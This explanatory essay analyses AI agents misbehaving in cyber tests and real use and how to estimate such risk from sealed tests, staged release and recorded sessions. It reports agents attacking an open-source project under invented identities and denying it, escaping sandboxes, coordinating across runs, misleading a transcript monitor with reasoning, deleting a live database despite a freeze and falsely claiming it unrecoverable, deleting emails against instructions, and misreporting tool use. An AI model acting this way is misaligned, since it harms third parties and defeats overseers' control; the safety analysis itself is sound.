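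The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. Much later, it recognised a real company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Giving the model an approved way to quit made far more difference. In replays where its instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

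In a July post, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, reasoning that Claude had believed the systems were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It now blames the incidents on biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open internet connection.

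The new explanation also calls for some caution, because it comes from close study of one transcript per model, and AI graders scored most of the replays. When Anthropic tried to read the models' internal states, it found only weak signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own story.

### When a test changes behaviour

A model that thinks it is only being tested may behave worse than it would in real use, because deceiving a simulated person hurts nobody and breaking into systems is the assignment in a hacking test. Such a test overstates the harm the model would knowingly do to real people.

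Anthropic later built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran it on several models. In every run Anthropic reviewed where a model did something severely harmful, the model had expressed a belief that at least part of the situation was fake. But the situation was fake, so the simulation can't show what these models would do if they were convinced it was real.

The same belief can also make a model behave better. A model that recognises a test of its honesty might be more honest in the test than in real use, so the test would understate the risk. Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions give a small hint of this. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when told that the operators wouldn't read them. This evidence comes from the model's answers rather than its actions, and Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large.

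The direction of a test's error depends on what the model thinks the test is for, so no single correction can turn a test result into a prediction about use. An agent can also do damage outside tests if it believes it is in one. A practice database and a live one may look almost identical from the command line, so an agent could delete a live database it mistook for practice data, without meaning to hurt anyone.

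### AISI's test on the live internet

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, by running seven models on them 122 times in total. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI allowed internet access so the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with hacking, and did not tell the agents not to interfere with anyone outside the test.

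In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent apparently thought the project was connected to its task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces. It invented people to vouch for the code and emailed the maintainers under false names. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and backed up the denial from a second account. A maintainer rejected the change.

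The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. The number of affected runs for each model can be calculated from AISI's totals.

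| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

The overall 8% depends heavily on the mix of models and would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The other five models' clean record is only somewhat reassuring, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each.

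### What the 8% means for ordinary coding

In every run, AISI asked the agent to hack something, with the usual filters off. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. None of these conditions apply when a developer asks an agent to make a date parser accept 29 February, so agents should not be expected to attack strangers in 8% of coding sessions.

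Still, AISI never told the agents to deceive anyone, and some of them misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Ordinary coding sessions can also combine a difficult task, an open network, vague limits and a user who isn't watching.

Anthropic looked for similar behaviour by giving agents simulated software engineering, data and operations tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. The table compares how often some of the models tried to do so with how often they did something severely harmful in the simulated hacking test.

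| Model | Severely harmful action, hacking (%) | Attempted sandbox escape, coding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

These rates are probably much higher than in normal use, because the tasks can't be finished by permitted means and an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Still, agents crossed boundaries in coding as well as in hacking. The models also rank quite differently in the two columns. Sonnet 4.6 did fairly well on the hacking test but worst on the coding tasks, so a model's result on one kind of work doesn't reliably predict its result on the other.

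Products have protections that the test agents lacked. Anthropic checked its safeguards against the records of the first three incidents and found that its cyber classifiers would have blocked all of them. Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like a normal hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack.

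### Closed tests with more realistic contents

The obvious lesson is that test environments need to be closed more securely. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. Willison found AISI's results "entirely unsurprising", given that the tests allowed open internet access and had no filters. OpenAI's case shows that the servers agents are allowed to reach need securing too. Someone also has to check that the network is closed, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular did properly.

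But a sealed test can also hide how an agent treats strangers, because it has no strangers in it. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that an earlier model's most worrying behaviour also appeared only later, in monitored use inside the company. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on pre-release tests and more on gradual rollout and live monitoring.

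I don't think this justifies running dangerous tests on the open internet. The sealed tests lacked a tempting route outside the task, and researchers can build one inside a closed environment. In Anthropic's simulated internet, agents showed much of the behavior seen in the real incidents. AISI reported on 28 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

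Simulations also let researchers investigate causes. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack without putting any outside company at risk. None of the eight released Claude models it tested carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack (exploit flaws in how a task is scored) carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This suggests that training that rewards cheating may contribute to such attacks. The experiment can't rule out that models behave differently when they believe the target is real, so monitoring real use still matters.

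### Changes after the incidents

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The company has taken measures to prevent agents from organising complex attacks on their own, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. Anthropic has since added monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Outside partners must now meet security requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Pre-release checks now include a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

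Clearer prompts would help, but probably not enough for long runs. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in bounds, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three more turns had passed. The original runs lasted hundreds of turns.

An agent's written reasoning can also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic says it is working to make the monitor harder to mislead.

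AISI now requires a specific justification for giving agents internet access. It also announced finer network controls for its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task as intended. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A post on 23 October examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the supply-chain attack.

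Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for the tests, so outside reviews matter. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyse only its agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in May. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. AISI also plans a METR review, but had not settled the review's scope when it published its incident report.

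## What widespread use can reveal about risk

An estimate of the harm from ordinary use has to start with how often agents get into dangerous situations, so it can't be made by multiplying the 8% from AISI's hacking tests by the number of coding sessions.

### Four factors

A simple model multiplies four factors to get the expected number of harmful events:

Harmful events = sessions × chance of a dangerous situation × chance that the agent acts harmfully in it × chance that nothing stops the action

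Suppose developers run a million sessions with a coding agent (these numbers are invented). In one session in 1,000, the agent has a login to a live database and some reason to change it. It tries to run a destructive command in 2% of those sessions, and half the time no person, classifier or permission setting stops the command. That makes 1,000 dangerous situations, 20 attempted destructive commands and 10 damaged databases, or one damaged database per 100,000 sessions.

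The model leaves out severity, which has to be weighed separately. One owner may restore a backup in minutes while another loses years of customer records, and each counts as one event. Averages can also hide differences in severity. In its February study, Anthropic scored the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. That average could come from deployments that all carried modest risk, or from a mix of many low-risk deployments and some very dangerous ones.

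| Factor | What a sealed test can show | What use can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Nothing | How many there are, from the vendor's logs |
| Dangerous situation | Nothing, because researchers choose the situations | How often it comes up, if someone can recognise it in the logs |
| Harmful action | How often the agent takes it in the scenarios tested | How often the agent takes it in real conditions |
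| Nothing stops it | Whether a sandbox or classifier would have stopped it | Whether users, reviewers and product limits did stop it |

A sealed test is mainly useful for the third factor, because researchers can put the agent in the dangerous situation every time instead of waiting for accidents. With the numbers above, 1,000 runs that each start with a realistic copy of a live database would produce about 20 destructive commands. In 1,000 ordinary sessions, the agent would face such a situation about once and would probably issue no destructive command.

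For a sandbox test to reveal a risk, researchers have to think of the situation in which it arises, and the agent has to behave as it would in real use. Models can often tell tests from real use. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 read trajectories and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified almost 100% of SWE-bench trajectories as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. This makes it harder to predict a model's behavior in real use from test results, although it doesn't prove that models behave differently when tested.

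The four factors can also affect one another. Auto mode lowers the fourth factor, but Anthropic also promotes it as a way to leave agents running for hours, which gives each session more chances to reach a dangerous situation.

### Rare events and clean results

If harm occurs in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 ordinary sessions will almost certainly miss it. Each session has a 0.99999 chance of going well, so the chance that all 1,000 do is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 99%. A million sessions would produce about 10 harmful events on average. The count would usually fall between 4 and 17, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000.

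A clean result still puts an upper limit on the rate. Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* independent attempts produce no events, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so a rate above 3/*n* would produce a clean result less than one time in 20.

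In the Trajectory Labs comparison, each Claude model in auto mode faced 720 prompt injections, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of 3/720, or about 0.4%. But they came from 72 scenarios with 10 attempts each. An attack that fails once against a model will probably fail the next nine times, so the repeats may add little information. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to 3/72, or about 4%.

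The best limit is probably between these two. Where it falls depends on how much the outcome varies when the same attack is repeated. The auto mode results can't be used to measure that variation because no attack succeeded. The true rate could be far below either limit, or even zero.

The tenfold difference matters at scale. If agents were attacked like this in a million sessions, a success rate of 0.4% would mean about 4,000 successful attacks, and 4% would mean about 40,000. The actual number also depends on the second factor, how many sessions include an attack, which the test didn't measure. The rule assumes that the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks agents will face, which is unlikely when attackers adapt.

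Researchers can learn more from a small test by recording how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each test query's probability of producing a harmful response, even when that probability was low. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tried more queries, so they could forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such a forecast depends on later queries resembling the tested ones, so it would do little to predict an accident caused by an unfamiliar set-up.

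### Three cases from real use

Replit sells a service that lets people build and host an application by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and according to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters.

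SaaStr says the biggest problem was that the development and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. A command that would normally have destroyed only practice data therefore destroyed real data. A sealed test doesn't include this risk, because all its data is disposable. The freeze was also only an instruction in the conversation, and according to SaaStr, Replit's design gave users no way to enforce it.

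The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but he did. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring backups. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development and live databases automatically. Current Replit documentation describes a separate live database for each published app. The cause of the agent's behaviour is less clear. Many accounts repeat the agent's own explanation, given when Lemkin questioned it, that it "panicked" when its database queries came back empty.

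The second accident involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and can connect to email, calendars and chat apps. OpenClaw handles more than code, but it works through tools in the same way. It first appeared in November 2025 under another name and became popular early in 2026. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that in February, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to shut it down.

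Yue had already tested the same instructions on what she called a "toy inbox", where they worked for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger, and she believes it was too much for the model to take in at once. OpenClaw then replaced the conversation with a summary that left out her instruction to wait. Long Claude Code sessions can lose instructions in the same way. Her test therefore lacked the real inbox's volume of data, which changed what was in the agent's context when it acted. Yue isn't certain of the whole explanation. She had tried to delete every instruction that told OpenClaw to be proactive, and thinks she may have missed one.

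OpenClaw's spread also exposed a problem caused by how owners configured it, not by anything the model did. By default, its control page is available only on the user's own machine, and the project recommends an encrypted connection for remote use. Many people put the page on the public internet instead. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January 2026. Researchers set up a sealed test correctly, or try to, so they don't learn from it how often users will leave the agent open to strangers.

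The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed copies of OpenClaw and linked 549 of them to earlier breaches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The exposed copies were vulnerable, but the count doesn't show how many owners were harmed, and OpenClaw may not have caused the breaches linked to the 549 copies.

Researchers can now build all three situations into a closed test. They could give an agent one database that holds both practice and "live" records, or an inbox large enough to force a summary, and count how often the agent goes wrong. Accidents in use are most useful for showing which situations to test. A sealed test can then measure the third factor with far less harm than further accidents would cause.

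### What popularity leaves out

An agent with millions of users and only a few well-known accidents might be safe, or most of the harm it caused might never have become public. If users notice and report one harmful event in ten, 10 harmful events in a million sessions would produce only one report.

Some harm is hard to notice. An agent might weaken a security check while fixing a date parser, and an attacker might use the gap a year later without anyone connecting the two. OpenAI had AI judges look for misbehaviour in millions of conversations, and the judges found some problems that users didn't appear to have noticed. The judges can be wrong, but their findings are a reason not to assume that nothing went wrong just because nobody complained. Some victims also notice harm but don't report it, perhaps because they blame themselves or don't want customers to know.

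The accidents above also don't show how often such accidents happen, because nobody has published how many Replit users had live data in a shared database, or how many people let OpenClaw manage a large inbox. OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub by early March 2026, but a star only means that someone bookmarked the project. The two counts of exposed copies don't give a rate either. Censys searched for two page titles based on OpenClaw's earlier names, so it could have missed copies with a new title. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 copies shared 28,663 internet addresses, so the total depends on whether a researcher counts copies or addresses.

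Even with a complete count of sessions, accident rates per session would be hard to compare, because a session can be one quick question or a job that runs all night. Anthropic says people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The same products could rank differently by accidents per hour, per command, or per session with access to a live system. Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible actions, which is a share of tool calls, has the same problem.

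Early users are also a poor guide to later ones. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned people who couldn't run a command line that the project was too dangerous for them. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, made installation easier and probably brought in more of those people. A good safety record among programmers who know how to restrict an agent wouldn't show what happens when less experienced users install it.

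The product can change while researchers are measuring it. Claude Code's switch to auto mode in August 2026 changed the fourth factor for many users at once, so an accident rate for the whole year would combine two different forms of supervision. Rates can also shift without a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT over time. For the typical type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

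### Tests built from recorded sessions

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to learn, before releasing a model, some of what its use would reveal. They take recent conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the resulting rate to forecast the rate after release. Once the model is released, they grade real conversations in the same way to check the forecast.

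The main study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. OpenAI's usual tests reuse conversations that made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The new method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in 7.

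The method had less of an advantage over the simple assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts beat that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average accuracy was no better. It did better in the categories where rates had changed most, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the real ChatGPT and the environment in which they generated the replies. They suspect the main cause was using a different software pipeline from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

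A realistic environment is harder to build for coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and outside services. Letting an unreleased model repeat old sessions on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools. To make the imitation realistic, they gave that model the original trajectory, the repository as it was during the original session, a store of past tool results and read-only access to some online services.

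They tested this on about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI's own staff. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of this extra help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own old sessions in simulation, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the originals. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

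Recorded sessions contain dangerous situations about as often as users create them, so these tests give an estimate of the second and third factors together. They reveal much less about the fourth, because the simulation stops after the agent's turn, before any user can react. The results for coding agents come from OpenAI employees, who work under company restrictions and probably understand the tool better than most customers do. The factor of 1.5 doesn't apply to the coding-agent results, because the ChatGPT study left out Codex.

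Rare events are also a problem. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At about four turns per session, which is typical for Claude Code, that is roughly one session in 50,000, so the invented rate of one damaged database per 100,000 sessions would be too low to measure. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and correcting for this in the estimate, but they haven't done it yet.

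The recordings also have to resemble future use. Sessions from the weeks when Codex could not go online would contain few of the situations that arose once users connected it to the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that a major product change or a more capable model can make old conversations a poor guide to future use.

Outsiders mostly lack recent recordings. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. OpenAI points out that people who volunteered their chats may have left out sensitive uses. Nobody has shown that a public collection works as well for coding agents. SWE-chat is an obvious candidate, but its sessions come from public repositories, so they are unlikely to include much work on private live systems.

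### Learning during release

In a staged release, a company gives a feature to a small group first, then to more people if nothing serious goes wrong. Anthropic released auto mode roughly this way, starting with Team plans and leaving Enterprise customers until later. In October, it announced that auto mode would soon be the default in most Claude apps.

Anthropic's staff also used it by default, and some of their findings came from near misses. In one long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked both actions. A near miss does no damage but still shows that a dangerous situation occurred and that the agent acted on it. In the invented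 example, counting near misses would raise the number of informative events from 10 to 20. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions produced these cases or how many harmful actions got past the classifier.

The first stage of a release can easily be too small to reveal rare accidents. If an accident happens once per 100,000 sessions, a stage with 10,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of producing one. A company that extends access after seeing no accidents in such a stage has learned little more than that very frequent accidents are unlikely.

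Privacy-preserving usage analysis, such as Anthropic's studies of Claude Code, can cover far more sessions, but researchers see only totals and groups of similar actions. Anthropic argues that many of its findings, such as how people change their supervision with experience, couldn't have come from pre-release tests. But the privacy protection removes some unusual cases. In the February study, the system left out groups of actions that came from too few customers, so if only a handful of companies let agents operate a certain kind of dangerous equipment, that use wouldn't appear in the results. The analysis is also limited to what the transcripts contain, and a deleted database looks much the same there whether or not the owner had a backup.

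Incident reports provide more detail about consequences, usually for one case at a time, but their coverage depends on who reports an incident and when. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) covers what happened to Yue's inbox. Editors created the entry on 18 June, almost four months after the event, and it links to a single news article. The case probably reached the press because a safety director at a large AI company had lost control of her own agent, and an accountant with the same problem might have got no coverage.

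The entries can also disagree on basic facts. OpenClaw "attempted" to delete emails according to the AI Incident Database, but deleted hundreds according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. An AI system wrote the summary in each OECD entry. Such records are useful for showing what kinds of accident are possible, but judging severity requires going back to the people involved.

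Combining these methods would work better than using any one alone. An incident report can reveal a new kind of accident, and researchers can then search usage data for the conditions that led to it. If a company finds that the agent can reach a live database in 1 session in 1,000, it has an estimate of the second factor without waiting for anyone to lose data. Researchers can measure the third factor in a sealed test.

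### Who bears the cost

The argument for gradual release is that some dangerous situations only become apparent once people use the product. Lemkin's team didn't know about the shared database, and Yue had tried her agent out before it went wrong. Accidents can also lead to quick fixes, and SaaStr says Masad announced changes within 72 hours. A company that held its product back indefinitely wouldn't learn any of this, and even tests built from recorded sessions need earlier users to record. If people are going to use agents anyway, it seems better to discover such problems with a few thousand users than with millions.

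The objection to learning about risk from widespread use is that other people suffer the accidents the company learns from. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that serious harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions. By the rule of three, it needs about 300,000 sessions without serious harm. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, those sessions will cause three harmful events on average, and the company will probably have to fix something and start counting again. What the company learns would justify three overwritten scratch files, but not three leaks of medical records.

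Users can accept some of this risk in return for a useful tool, though many don't know how large it is. Third parties usually have no choice. The executives in Lemkin's database hadn't agreed to let an agent manage their records, and neither had the open-source maintainers who received false emails during AISI's live tests. A small first stage limits how many people an accident can affect only if the agent's reach is also limited. If one early user's agent can publish a popular software package, it could harm thousands of people who have never used the agent.

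Gradual release is therefore easiest to defend where mistakes are reversible and mostly affect people who chose to take part. A company can partly arrange this by giving early users separate practice databases, working backups and a stop button that works from a phone. When harm can't be undone, too many clean sessions are needed and each failure does too much harm. A company then has more reason to keep the agent away from the dangerous system altogether, which lowers the second factor even if nobody knows the third.
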